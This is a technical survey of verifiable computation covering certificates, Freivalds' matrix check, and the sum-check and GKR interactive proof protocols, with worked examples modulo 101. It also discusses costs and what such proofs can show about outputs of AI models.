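# General-purpose verifiable computation: what it costs and what it can prove about AI outputs

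## Certificates, and problems that lack them

Verifiable computation is a field on the border between complexity theory and cryptography. It studies how one party, the prover, can run a computation for another, the verifier, and convince it that the result is correct. Checking the prover's argument takes the verifier far less work than repeating the computation. The prover might be a cloud company and the verifier a customer with a laptop. Or the prover might be an AI company running a large model, and the verifier a client who wants to know that an answer came from the model they paid for.

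Researchers worked out the foundations in the 1980s and early 1990s, but for a long time nobody could use them. Thaler (2022) estimates in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that a naive implementation would take trillions of years to generate a proof for even a very short computation. Working systems now use much better protocols, but these still require a lot of computation, so this section begins with problems that don't need them.

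### Answers that are easy to check

Suppose someone claims that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Finding the two factors takes some searching, but checking them takes one multiplication. The same goes for a satisfying assignment of a logical formula, which is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the formula true. Finding one can be very hard, but anyone who has one can check it by substituting the values into the formula.

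In both cases the answer is its own proof. Other answers need extra data, which computer scientists call a certificate. Suppose the question is whether the points of a network can be split into two groups so that every link runs from one group to the other. A "no" alone gives the user little evidence, but a closed loop of odd length proves it, because the two groups would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible when its length is odd. The user doesn't need to know that such a loop exists whenever the answer is "no", only that finding one rules out the split.

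*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys this way of writing software. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y together with a certificate w. A separate checker accepts the triple (x, y, w) only if w shows that y is correct for x. Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the survey, adopted the approach for their algorithm library LEDA after at least two of its major programs turned out to be incorrect on release despite extensive testing. LEDA's program for one matching problem on networks has 280 lines of code, but a user has to trust only the 26-line checker to rely on an output it accepts.

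Matrix multiplication has a check of a different kind, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Someone hands over three n-by-n matrices A, B and C and claims that C = AB. The check has three lines:

1. Pick a random vector x with n entries.
2. Compute Bx, then A(Bx), and separately Cx.
3. Accept if A(Bx) equals Cx, and otherwise reject.

The analysis is simplest when the entries come from a finite field, a finite number system with exact addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The integers modulo a prime p are the standard example. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1, so dividing by 3 means multiplying by 5. Nearly all verifiable computation protocols use finite fields because the arithmetic needs no rounding and no number outgrows its storage.

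If C is wrong, then AB − C has some row z with a nonzero entry, say in position i. Once the other entries of x are fixed, exactly one of the p possible values for the i-th entry makes the product of z and x zero, so a wrong C passes the check with probability at most 1/p. With p = 2 that is one half, and twenty independent rounds bring it below one in a million. With a prime of about sixty bits, one round is enough.

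Freivalds' check takes about 3n² multiplications, while the schoolbook way of computing the product takes n³. For n = 10,000 that is 300 million against a trillion. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) describes a faster method from OpenAI, in which the number of operations grows roughly as n^2.25. For large enough matrices, Freivalds' check still takes fewer operations, since its count grows only as n². In November 2026 OpenAI proved that no method has an exponent lower than 9/4, so no future method can close the gap between multiplying and checking. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this refutes an old conjecture that matrices could be multiplied in nearly as few steps as it takes to write them out.

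The randomness seems to matter here. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) describes removing even part of it while keeping verification faster than multiplication as a longstanding challenge. The paper's algorithms cover the case where C has only a few wrong entries, so AB − C is sparse.

Freivalds' check also needs no certificate, only C itself. McConnell and colleagues give a short argument that this can't work for a hard yes-or-no question. If a checker could judge bare answers quickly, one could give it "yes" and then "no" and keep whichever it accepted, which would solve the problem quickly without a prover. For short answers to hard questions, the prover therefore has to supply some extra data.

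### Answers with no known short certificate

For many questions, nobody knows what that extra data could be. One example is counting exactly how many assignments satisfy a formula. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible assignments. The prover can show that at least five of them work by listing five, but to show that exactly five work, it also has to rule out all the rest, and nobody knows a short way to do that for every formula.

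Complexity theory gives reason to doubt that exact counts always have short certificates. A certificate for a count of zero would prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable certificates, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. If every unsatisfiable formula had such a certificate, the two classes would be the same, which most researchers doubt. McConnell and colleagues prove more generally that a yes-or-no problem can have short, quickly checkable certificates for both answers only if it lies in both classes.

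The final state of a long simulation is a different case. Suppose a program advances a model of the atmosphere through a billion time steps. Theorists would call this an easy problem because anyone can recompute the answer in time proportional to the length of the run, but the verifier wants to avoid recomputing it. Walfish and Blumberg point out in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* that many ordinary computations are not inherently easier to check than to perform.

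The output of a large neural network also lacks a certificate. A large language model may carry out many billions of multiplications to produce one word, but almost any model could have produced that word. If the operator secretly swapped in a cheaper model, the text might read just as well. Freivalds' check could help verify matrix products inside the network, but only if the prover handed over the intermediate values, and the verifier would still have to check the operations between those products.

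### The trace as a universal certificate

In one sense, every computation has a certificate in its trace, the complete record of the run with every intermediate value. If the claimed output is wrong, any trace leading to it must contain at least one invalid step, which a verifier can find by checking every step. But as Walfish and Blumberg note, reading the whole trace is as much work as running the program.

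Checking a random sample of steps doesn't solve the problem, because a cheating prover needs only one false step, after which every other step can follow correctly from the false value. A verifier who inspects a thousand random steps out of a trillion has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the false step.

McConnell and colleagues turn the trace into a general theorem. Every deterministic program that accepts all inputs, they prove, has a certifying version that runs at most a constant factor slower, provided that someone has a formal proof that the program is correct. The certificate in their construction has three parts:

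- the text of the program P
- the formal proof that P always stops and that its output always meets the specification
- the trace of P on the input x

The checker runs a proof checker on the second part and an interpreter on the third. If both pass, then P outputs y on x and every output of P is correct, so y is correct.

The theorem surprised the researchers who proved it, because they had set out to show that some programs could not become certifying without losing efficiency. They acknowledge that the construction is not practical, since it needs a formal correctness proof and people use certificates mostly when such a proof is out of reach. The theorem is also weaker for programs that promise a correct result only for a certain set of inputs, because a certifying version must handle inputs outside that set as well. For the task "run this program, which is guaranteed to halt", no certifying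 version can always halt, because it would have to solve the halting problem. A weaker certifying version, which may run forever on inputs outside the set, always exists.

The theorem does not solve the main problem for a verifier with little computing power. The constant factor applies to producing the certificate, but the interpreter still has to go through the whole trace. Such a verifier needs a way to be convinced that a valid trace exists without reading it.

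### What a proof system has to deliver

In 1991 Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy described a setup in which "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", even if the supercomputers ran untested hardware and unreliable software. General-purpose verifiable computation still has that aim. The verifier should not have to trust the prover, and should do far less work than the computation takes. The prover should not have to do far more work than the computation alone requires. The method should work for any efficient program, not only for problems with a convenient structure.

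That last condition is strict because a proof system's guarantee has to hold even if the prover is broken, lazy or actively trying to deceive. Some other checks depend on how errors occur. Walfish and Blumberg point out that running a job on several machines helps only if the machines fail independently, and that auditing a sample of results helps only if wrong results are fairly common.

Suppose the prover claims that y = f(x). Completeness means that the verifier accepts if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol. The soundness error is the highest probability, taken only over the verifier's random choices, that the verifier accepts a false claim, given the worst-case input and the most effective cheating strategy. Freivalds' check has perfect completeness and a soundness error of at most 1/p.

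Textbook definitions allow a soundness error as large as 1/3 because repetition shrinks it quickly. If the verifier accepts only when all 81 independent runs pass, the error falls from 1/3 to less than 2^−128, a common target in cryptography.

To catch one false step in a trillion, a verifier usually has the prover encode the trace so redundantly that a single false step corrupts the encoding almost everywhere, then checks the encoding at a few random places. The sum-check and GKR protocols apply the same principle through a series of questions and answers. In both cases, the prover must not know the questions in advance, because it could then prepare consistent answers without a valid trace.

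Many systems therefore make the prover commit first. A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a large piece of data. The prover sends the fingerprint, the verifier chooses its questions, and the prover reveals only the parts the verifier asked about, with evidence that they match the fingerprint. Since the fingerprint is much shorter than the data, some pieces of data must share the same fingerprint. The scheme is secure only because finding two such pieces would take an infeasible amount of computing.

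The literature distinguishes proofs from arguments. A proof, in the strict sense, is sound against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power, while an argument is sound only against provers with bounded computing power. As Thaler explains, convincing "proofs" of false statements may well exist in an argument system, as long as finding one would require breaking some piece of cryptography. Freivalds' check is sound against any prover. SNARKs, the short single-message systems that most practical work now uses, are arguments, as the A in the name indicates, though engineers commonly call the string that a SNARK prover sends a "proof".

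Arguments give a weaker guarantee than plain interactive proofs, but they can have properties those proofs lack, such as being checkable by a third party. A record of an interactive session convinces nobody who wasn't there, because the two participants could have agreed on the questions beforehand. A single message that anyone can check avoids this problem, which matters if the result must eventually convince a court or a regulator.

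Zero-knowledge is a separate property that designers can add to a protocol or leave out. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Thaler uses a password as an example. Alice picks a secret x and publishes h(x), where h is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Later she wants to show Bob that she published it. Sending him x would prove it, but would also let him impersonate her. A zero-knowledge proof that she knows a suitable x convinces Bob without giving him anything he can reuse. For the owner of a commercial AI model, the secret would be the model's weights. The three-part certificate of McConnell and colleagues reveals the program text, and they suggest zero-knowledge proofs as a possible way to avoid this.

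### Price and meaning

The value of verifiable computation depends partly on how much extra work proving takes. Walfish and Blumberg accepted some overhead for the prover because "we expect assurance to have a price". In 2015, they judged that no system was yet practical enough to raise venture capital for a startup. For certain favorable computations, the best provers at the time did 10 to 100 times as much work as running the computation required.

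It also matters exactly what statement is proved, because small gaps can make a large difference. McConnell and colleagues warn against the classic mistake of checking only that a sorting program's output is in order. A program that always returned 1, 2, 3 would pass that check, so the checker must also confirm that the output contains the same items as the input.

In their three-part certificate, a proof of execution can replace the trace, because it establishes that a stated program on a stated input gives a stated output. The larger gap is the second part, a proof that the program's outputs are correct, which a proof of execution does not provide. Someone can write that second proof for a sorting program, because "correct" has an exact definition there, but nobody has written the specification it would need for a language model answering a medical question.

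## Theory: the sum-check and GKR protocols

A verifier who can't read a long trace needs a way to catch even a single false step by asking a few random questions. The sum-check and GKR protocols use low-degree polynomials for this, because two different ones can take the same value at only a small share of points.

### Why different polynomials rarely agree

The one-variable case follows from the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, over a finite field as well as over the real numbers. If f and h are different polynomials of degree at most d, then f − h is nonzero and has at most d roots, so f and h agree at no more than d points. For example, two different straight lines modulo 101 meet in at most one point, so they differ at a random point with probability at least 100/101.

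The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. Let f be a nonzero polynomial of total degree d, meaning that the exponents in any one term add up to at most d. If every coordinate of a point is picked at random from a finite field F with |F| elements, then f is zero at that point with probability at most d/|F|.

The proof removes one variable at a time. Let k be the highest power of x₁ in f. The coefficient of that power is a nonzero polynomial in the other variables, with degree at most d − k, so by the same lemma with one variable fewer it vanishes with probability at most (d − k)/|F|. If it doesn't vanish, f is then a polynomial of degree k in x₁ alone, and a random x₁ is a root with probability at most k/|F|. The two bounds add up to d/|F|. Freivalds' check is the case d = 1, since the product of a wrong row with the random vector is a polynomial of degree 1 in the vector's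 entries.

The lemma applies to polynomials, so a table of data must first be turned into one. Suppose the table has 2^n entries, each labeled with a string of n bits. Its multilinear extension is the unique polynomial of degree at most one in each variable that equals the corresponding entry at every 0/1 input. For a table with entries 3 and 8, labeled 0 and 1, the extension is 3(1 − x) + 8x = 3 + 5x. At x = 2 it equals 13, which is not in the table. The extension of a larger table is likewise a sum of its entries, each multiplied by a polynomial that is 1 at that entry's label and 0 at every other label, such as (1 − x₁)x₂ for the label 01.

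The total degree of the extension is at most n, so two tables that differ in even one entry have extensions that agree on at most a fraction n/|F| of all points. A table of a trillion entries needs n = 40 variables. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) reports experiments modulo the prime 2^61 − 1. In that field, changing one of the trillion entries leaves the extension unchanged at fewer than 2 in every 10^17 points.

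One random evaluation would therefore expose the false entry, but the verifier would have to go through the whole table to evaluate the extension. The sum-check protocol leaves that work to the prover.

### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol around 1990. Both sides know a polynomial g in n variables, with degree at most d in each. The prover claims that H is the sum of g over all 2^n inputs made of zeros and ones. The verifier can evaluate g at one point, but 2^n evaluations would take too long.

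1. In round 1 the prover sends a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable. It should equal the sum of g(X, b₂, …, bₙ) over all 0/1 values of b₂ to bₙ. The verifier checks that g₁ has degree at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H. Then it picks a random field element r₁, the challenge, and sends it to the prover.
2. In each later round j the prover sends gⱼ(X), which should equal the sum of g(r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁, X, bⱼ₊₁, …, bₙ) over the remaining 0/1 values. The verifier checks the degree again, checks that gⱼ(0) + gⱼ(1) = gⱼ₋₁(rⱼ₋₁), and picks a new challenge rⱼ.
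3. After round n the verifier evaluates g(r₁, …, rₙ) on its own and accepts if the result equals gₙ(rₙ).

An honest prover always passes. If H is wrong, the correct g₁ would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different polynomial of degree at most d, which agrees with the correct one at no more than d points. Unless r₁ is one of those points, the prover enters round 2 with another false claim, about a sum with one fewer variable. The same happens in every round, and after the last one the verifier computes the true value itself and rejects if the claim is still false. The prover has n chances to escape, each with probability at most d/|F|, so the soundness error is at most nd/|F|. This bound holds however much computing power the prover has.

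Without the degree check, which is easy to overlook, a prover working modulo 101 could send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals the correct g₁ everywhere except at 0, where it takes whatever value makes the sum match the claim. The verifier could catch the prover only if the challenge were 0.

### A worked example modulo 101

The formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃ has three satisfying assignments: x₃ must be true, and so must at least one of the others. To turn a formula into a polynomial, replace "a AND b" with ab, "a OR b" with a + b − ab and "NOT a" with 1 − a. This gives

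g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)x₃,

which is 1 at the satisfying assignments and 0 at the other five. The number of satisfying assignments is then the sum of g over all eight 0/1 inputs, and the prover claims that it is 3.

| Round | Prover's message | Value at 0 plus value at 1 | Challenge | Value at the challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | X + 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 − 4X | 5 + 1 = 6 | 7 | 78 |
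| 3 | 78X | 0 + 78 = 78 | 10 | 73 |

In round 2 the value at the challenge is 5 − 28 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101. For the last check the verifier computes g(5, 7, 10) = (5 + 7 − 35) × 10 = −230, which is 73 modulo 101. This matches the value of the prover's round 3 polynomial at the challenge 10, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 4. The correct message, X + 1, would fail the verifier's check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover therefore sends 2X + 1, which passes because 1 + 3 = 4. The two polynomials differ by X, which is zero only at X = 0, so the prover gets away with the lie in round 1 only if the challenge is 0, a chance of 1 in 101.

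After the challenge 5, the prover is committed to 11, but the correct value is 6. It might send 10 − 9X next, which passes the sum test because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, and hope that the next challenge is 1. If the challenge is 7 instead, the prover has to defend 48 when the correct value is 78. It could send 48X in the last round, which also passes the sum test. But at the challenge 10 this polynomial gives 76, while the verifier's own evaluation of g gives 73, so the verifier rejects. Over three rounds, the prover's chance of success is at most 3/101, or about 3 percent. Modulo 2^61 − 1, it would be about 1 in 10^18.

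With eight inputs, the verifier could have done the count itself. For a formula with 100 variables, the protocol takes 100 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial, which takes about as much work as reading the formula. The prime must exceed 2^100, because otherwise the protocol would prove only the count's remainder modulo the prime. Exact counting therefore has a short interactive proof, even though no short certificate for it is known.

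The prover is the bottleneck. In round j, it sums 2^(n−j) terms for each value it computes, which adds up to about 2^n over all the rounds. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) names this as the protocol's main limitation for general-purpose computing, because even an honest prover needs more than polynomial time. The protocol is useful for outsourcing only if the sum is about as small as the computation itself.

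### From one sum to a whole circuit

The GKR protocol, which Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008, uses sum-check in this way. The full version is in *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017). The protocol starts from an arithmetic circuit, in which each gate adds or multiplies two numbers. The gates are arranged in layers, with the output in layer 0 and the input in layer D, and each gate in layer i takes both of its numbers from layer i + 1.

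The prover evaluates the circuit and sends the output. The verifier can't check the output directly, so the two run a sum-check that reduces the claim about layer 0, the output layer, to a claim about layer 1. They repeat this for each layer until the only remaining claim is about the input, which the verifier has.

Let Vᵢ be the table of gate values in layer i, indexed by the binary labels of the gates, and use the same letter for its multilinear extension. Two more tables describe the wiring. addᵢ₊₁(z, x, y) is 1 if gate z of layer i adds the values of gates x and y of layer i + 1, and 0 otherwise. multᵢ₊₁(z, x, y) does the same for multiplication. After replacing these with their multilinear extensions as well, the link between neighboring layers is

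Vᵢ(z) = Σ [ addᵢ₊₁(z, x, y) · (Vᵢ₊₁(x) + Vᵢ₊₁(y)) + multᵢ₊₁(z, x, y) · Vᵢ₊₁(x) · Vᵢ₊₁(y) ],

where the sum runs over all 0/1 labels x and y.

If z is the label of a gate, every term of the sum is zero except one, which is that gate's addition or multiplication. The equation also holds when z is a random point that labels no gate, because both sides are polynomials of degree at most one in each coordinate of z, and the values at the 0/1 points, where the two sides agree, determine such a polynomial uniquely.

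The right-hand side has the form sum-check needs. If layer i + 1 has 2^s gates, the sum runs over 2s variables, and the bracketed expression has degree at most 2 in each. At the end of sum-check, the verifier must evaluate that expression at a random pair of points u and v. It computes the two wiring polynomials itself and asks the prover for Vᵢ₊₁(u) and Vᵢ₊₁(v).

One claim about layer i has now become two claims about layer i + 1. The protocol merges them so that the number of claims doesn't double at every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues use a line that passes through u at t = 0 and v at t = 1. The prover sends a polynomial h(t), of degree at most s, which should equal Vᵢ₊₁ along this line. The verifier checks that h(0) and h(1) match the two claimed values, picks a random t, and keeps only the claim that Vᵢ₊₁ equals h(t) at that point on the line. If either claimed value was false, h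 differs from the correct polynomial and agrees with it at no more than s points.

In *Libra*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2019) prefer a method from Chiesa and colleagues, in which the verifier picks random α and β and the next sum-check proves the combination αVᵢ₊₁(u) + βVᵢ₊₁(v). This needs no extra message from the prover.

A circuit that computes (a + b)(c + d) illustrates the whole procedure. With inputs 2, 3, 4 and 6, again modulo 101, layer 1 holds the sums 5 and 10, so V₁(x) = 5 + 5x. The single output gate multiplies the values of gates 0 and 1, which gives the wiring polynomial (1 − x)y. The prover claims that the output is 50, so it must show that (1 − x)y · V₁(x) · V₁(y) adds up to 50 over the four 0/1 pairs (x, y).

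- The prover sends 50 − 50X². Its values at 0 and 1 are 50 and 0, which add up to 50. The challenge 3 gives −400, or 4.
- The prover sends 2Y + 2Y². Its values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 4, which add up to 4. The challenge 4 gives 40.
- The prover reports V₁(3) = 20 and V₁(4) = 25. The verifier computes (1 − 3) × 4 × 20 × 25 = −4,000, which is 40 modulo 101, as required.
- To merge the two claims, the prover sends h(t) = 20 + 5t. The verifier sees that h(0) = 20 and h(1) = 25, picks t = 6, and is left with the single claim V₁(9) = 50.

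Another sum-check and another merge turn this into a claim about the input table at one random point. The verifier can compute the input's extension, V₂(w₁, w₂) = 2 + 2w₁ + w₂ + w₁w₂, on its own. If the random point were (8, 2), the prover's value would have to be 36.

The verifier never sees the gate values between input and output. A prover that starts with a false output must carry a false claim from layer to layer until a random challenge happens to make the claim true or the verifier checks the last claim against the input. With the line method, a layer whose successor has 2^s gates adds at most 4s/|F| to the soundness error through its sum-check and s/|F| through the merge. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) covers a variant of this argument. It gives a computer-checked proof of the central probability bound and connects that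 bound to the verifier with a pen-and-paper argument.

### Costs, and the condition on the wiring

Let S be the number of gates, D the depth and N the length of the input. The number of rounds and the communication grow as D log S, and the soundness error is on the order of D log S/|F|. The verifier's time is proportional to N + D log S, plus the number of outputs and the time to evaluate the wiring polynomials.

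*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), which sets the protocol as a task for language-model agents, counts one prover message for the output and, for each layer of 2^s gates, 2s messages for the sum-check and one for the merge. In a circuit with 100 layers of about a million gates (2^20) each, every layer needs 40 sum-check polynomials with three coefficients each and one merging polynomial with 21. The whole proof for this circuit of 105 million gates is about 14,000 numbers, or 110 kilobytes if the arithmetic is modulo 2^61 − 1. The soundness error is below 1 in 10^14.

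The verifier's work depends much more on the circuit's depth than on its size, so the protocol works best for computations that do many things in parallel. A program that performs a billion steps one after another on a few numbers becomes a very narrow circuit a billion layers deep, and checking the proof saves the verifier no work over running the program. An atmospheric model with a billion time steps also requires the verifier to process at least a billion layers, but each step updates millions of grid cells at once, so this is a small fraction of the full calculation.

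The other condition is that the verifier can evaluate the wiring polynomials without reading the whole circuit, because it has no more time to read the circuit than to evaluate it. This is easy for circuits with a regular pattern. For example, if gate z always takes its inputs from the gates labeled z0 and z1, the wiring polynomial is a product with one small factor per bit of the label, and the verifier can evaluate it in about log S steps.

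Goldwasser and colleagues prove their theorem for log-space uniform circuits, which are families of circuits that a program can print using working memory proportional to log S. Such a circuit has a short description even if it is huge, but the verifier doesn't always have a fast way to evaluate the wiring polynomials from that description. Computations that need very little memory, such as printing a log-space uniform circuit, have circuits with wiring simple enough for the verifier to evaluate without help. The verifier therefore asks the prover for the values of the original circuit's wiring polynomials and has it prove them with the simple version of the protocol.

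If a circuit has no short description, the verifier can evaluate the wiring polynomials in advance. The points where it needs their values depend only on its own random challenges, so it can choose the challenges before it knows the input, spend time proportional to the size of the circuit or more, and store the few resulting values. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the verifier can use these values only once, because after one run the prover knows the challenges. Thaler's protocol for data-parallel work shortens the preparation when the same subcircuit runs on many pieces of data, to time proportional to the size of one copy, however many copies there are.

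### How the prover became fast

The theoretical breakthrough in the 2008 theorem was a prover that runs in time polynomial in S, but such a prover can still be hopelessly slow. A naive prover sums the link equation term by term over all combinations of gates. Thaler estimates that this takes S³ operations or more, which is 10^18 for a circuit of a million gates.

Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler reduced this to S log S in 2012 and built the first implementation. They noticed that almost all the terms are zero, because most pairs of gates don't feed the gate in question. Each gate contributes to a single term of each sum, so the prover can keep a list of gates and go through it once per round. But the list never gets shorter, and a layer of S gates has about 2 log S rounds. According to Thaler, the logarithmic factor alone slows the prover by well over an order of magnitude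 for circuits with a few million gates.

Thaler removed the logarithmic factor in 2013 for circuits with regular wiring. If gate p multiplies gates p0 and p1 of the next layer, the prover can sum over p alone instead of over all pairs of gates, with Vᵢ₊₁(p, 0) · Vᵢ₊₁(p, 1) as the main factor. The table behind this sum is full instead of sparse, and it halves in every round. When a challenge r fixes a variable, each pair of entries that differ only in that variable merges into (1 − r) times the first plus r times the second. The total work is S + S/2 + S/4 + …, which is less than 2S.

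In Thaler's experiments, this made the prover 200 to 250 times faster than the 2012 implementation. For a 512-by-512 matrix multiplication written as a circuit, the prover took 37.85 seconds, compared with 6.07 seconds for evaluating the circuit without a proof. The verifier took a tenth of a second.

In 2019, Xie and colleagues achieved a prover running time proportional to S for any layered circuit, including irregular ones, by splitting each layer's sum-check into two phases. A typical part of the sum has the form f₁(x, y) · f₂(x) · f₃(y), where f₁ describes the wiring and is almost always zero. In the first phase, only x varies. The prover passes once over the gates, and each gate adds one term to a table h(x), the sum of f₁(x, y) · f₃(y) over all y. This leaves a sum-check on h(x) · f₂(x), a product of two full tables that halve in size every round. Once the challenges have fixed x,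 the prover passes over the gates again to build a table in y and runs the same kind of sum-check on it. The verifier still needs the wiring to have a short description.

"Linear" here means that the number of finite-field operations grows in proportion to the number of gates. Proving can still take much longer than running the original program, because the program first has to become a circuit, which may be far larger, and field arithmetic is slower than a processor's built-in arithmetic. In Thaler's tests, multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices took 2.17 seconds with ordinary 64-bit integers and 9.11 seconds modulo 2^61 − 1, before any proving.

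### A direct protocol for matrix multiplication

For matrix products one can do better than any circuit. Let C = AB for n-by-n matrices, with n a power of two. Treat each matrix as a table whose labels consist of a row number and a column number in binary, and use the same letters for the multilinear extensions. Then for all points p and q,

C(p, q) = Σ A(p, k) · B(k, q),

where the sum runs over the n binary labels k. When p and q are labels of a row and a column, this is the definition of the matrix product. Both sides have degree at most one in every coordinate of p and q, so by uniqueness they agree everywhere.

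The prover first sends C. The verifier picks random points p and q and evaluates C(p, q), which differs from the true value with overwhelming probability if C has a wrong entry. The two sides then run a sum-check on A(p, k) · B(k, q), which has only log₂ n variables. Finally, the verifier evaluates A(p, r) and B(r, q), where r is the random point formed by the sum-check challenges.

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With p = 2 and q = 3, the verifier finds C(2, 3) = 100. The prover sends (5 + X)(8 + 2X), whose values at 0 and 1, 40 and 60, sum to 100. At the challenge X = 4, the polynomial equals 9 × 16, and the verifier confirms from the original matrices that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16.

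The prover can compute the product with any algorithm, including the fastest known. Fixing p reduces A to a row of n numbers, and fixing q reduces B to a column. This takes about n² steps, and the sum-check on the row and column takes about n more. In Thaler's measurements, the proof added 0.03 seconds to the prover's work for 1,024-by-1,024 matrices and 0.13 seconds for 2,048-by-2,048 matrices, where the multiplication took 73.65 seconds in field arithmetic. Almost all of the overhead came from replacing integers with field elements.

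Freivalds' check already verifies a single matrix product with about as much work for the verifier as sum-check, and no extra work for the prover. The sum-check version is more useful when products are chained, because it needs just one value of each matrix. Suppose a prover squares a matrix k times. Freivalds' check would require it to send all the intermediate matrices. Sum-check instead reduces a claim about one value of the last matrix to claims about two values of the matrix before it. The merging step combines these into one claim, and the process repeats back to the input matrix. The verifier sees only the input and the output.

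Thaler applies this to the diameter of a network, which is the greatest distance, counted in links, between any two of its points. For a network of a million points, the prover sends a few kilobytes, whereas earlier methods would have needed a matrix with 10^12 entries.

### What was new in 2008

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai introduced a closely related model in the same year. For several years nobody knew how much more interactive proofs could do than ordinary certificates. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan then used sum-check to show that interactive proofs can verify the answers to exact counting problems. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This result is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that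 have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier.

The other direction of the equation, that interactive proofs cannot go beyond PSPACE, was already known. An algorithm can find a prover's best strategy by exploring all possible conversations one after another, so it needs to store only one conversation at a time.

These theorems put no limit on the honest prover's running time. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives that time as 2^O(M log M) for a computation that uses memory M. An all-powerful prover is a fair assumption for problems that no fast algorithm can solve, but the bound is also too high for easy problems. A computation that needs only log N bits of working memory finishes in polynomial time, while the bound on the prover's time is about N^(log log N), which is more than polynomial.

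Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum asked which efficient computations an efficient prover can prove. They called such a prover a "muggle", the Harry Potter word for a person without magic. Earlier protocols turned the whole computation into one algebraic expression whose value the prover had to prove. Their protocol goes through the circuit layer by layer, which keeps each sum small. Later papers call such proofs doubly efficient because the honest prover runs in time polynomial in the computation's running time, and the verifier takes much less time than the computation itself. Soundness still holds against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

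Efficient provers already existed when GKR appeared in 2008. A 1991 scheme by Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy has one, but it needs a long proof string that the prover can't change once the verifier starts asking questions. Joe Kilian kept the string fixed with a cryptographic hash function, which makes the result an argument instead of a proof. GKR has no fixed string, and the prover has to justify each value it supplies using the next layer down in the circuit.

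The GKR theorem does not cover deep circuits. In 2016 Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum gave a protocol for long sequential computations that use limited memory. It covers computations with polynomial memory and running time up to N^((log N)^δ) for some small constant δ, which is slightly more than polynomial. The verifier runs in time polynomial in N, and the number of rounds is constant.

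In their approach, the prover sends the machine's complete state at several points in the computation, which splits a claim about T steps into many claims about shorter runs. If the original claim is false, at least one of the shorter claims is false too. Checking all of them would save no work, and a random sample would probably miss the false one, as with the steps of a trace. The protocol therefore has to spread the error first. The amount of memory the machine uses matters because the verifier must have time to process the states.

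*Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler way of spreading it. The intermediate states of many runs form a table with one row per run, and the prover sends checksums of the columns. The checksums are long enough that any two tables matching them differ in more than 2d rows, for a chosen number d. If the prover cheats, either no table within d rows of the true one matches the checksums, or exactly one does. In the second case, the matching table contains a false short claim, which is exposed by running the protocol on the short claims. In both cases, many rows of the true table would have to change for it to meet the verifier's conditions, so a small random selection of rows will reveal a problem. The selected runs then go through the same procedure again.

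| Result | Computations covered | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shamir, around 1990 | memory M, any running time | 2^O(M log M) | polynomial in M and N |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2008 | log-space uniform circuits of size S and depth D | polynomial in S | N times a polynomial in D and log S |
| Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016 | polynomial memory, T up to N^((log N)^δ) for a small δ | polynomial in T | polynomial in N |
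| Berger and colleagues, 2025 | polynomial memory, T up to N^O(√(log N / log log N)) | polynomial in T | polynomial in N |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | polynomial memory, T up to N^O(log N) | polynomial in T | polynomial in N |

The newest paper, by Chen and colleagues, aims for a doubly efficient proof for every problem in PSPACE. They think their direct construction is more likely to achieve this than earlier constructions, which would need a batching method so efficient that it seems hard to build.

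### What works without cryptographic assumptions

Interactive proofs with an efficient prover cover any computation that fits a shallow circuit with a short description, on an input that the verifier holds. This includes matrix products, counting queries on a database, and the same job repeated over many pieces of data. The protocols are fast enough to run for these computations. They also cover long sequential programs that use little memory, but mainly as a theoretical result, because a prover whose running time is polynomial in the program's running time T can still be far slower than the program.

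A program that runs for a long time and also needs a lot of memory isn't covered, and there is reason to think it can't be with a short conversation. The method of exploring all conversations would turn such a proof into an algorithm that needs little more memory than one conversation and the verifier's notes. Most researchers doubt that every efficient program can run in so little memory.

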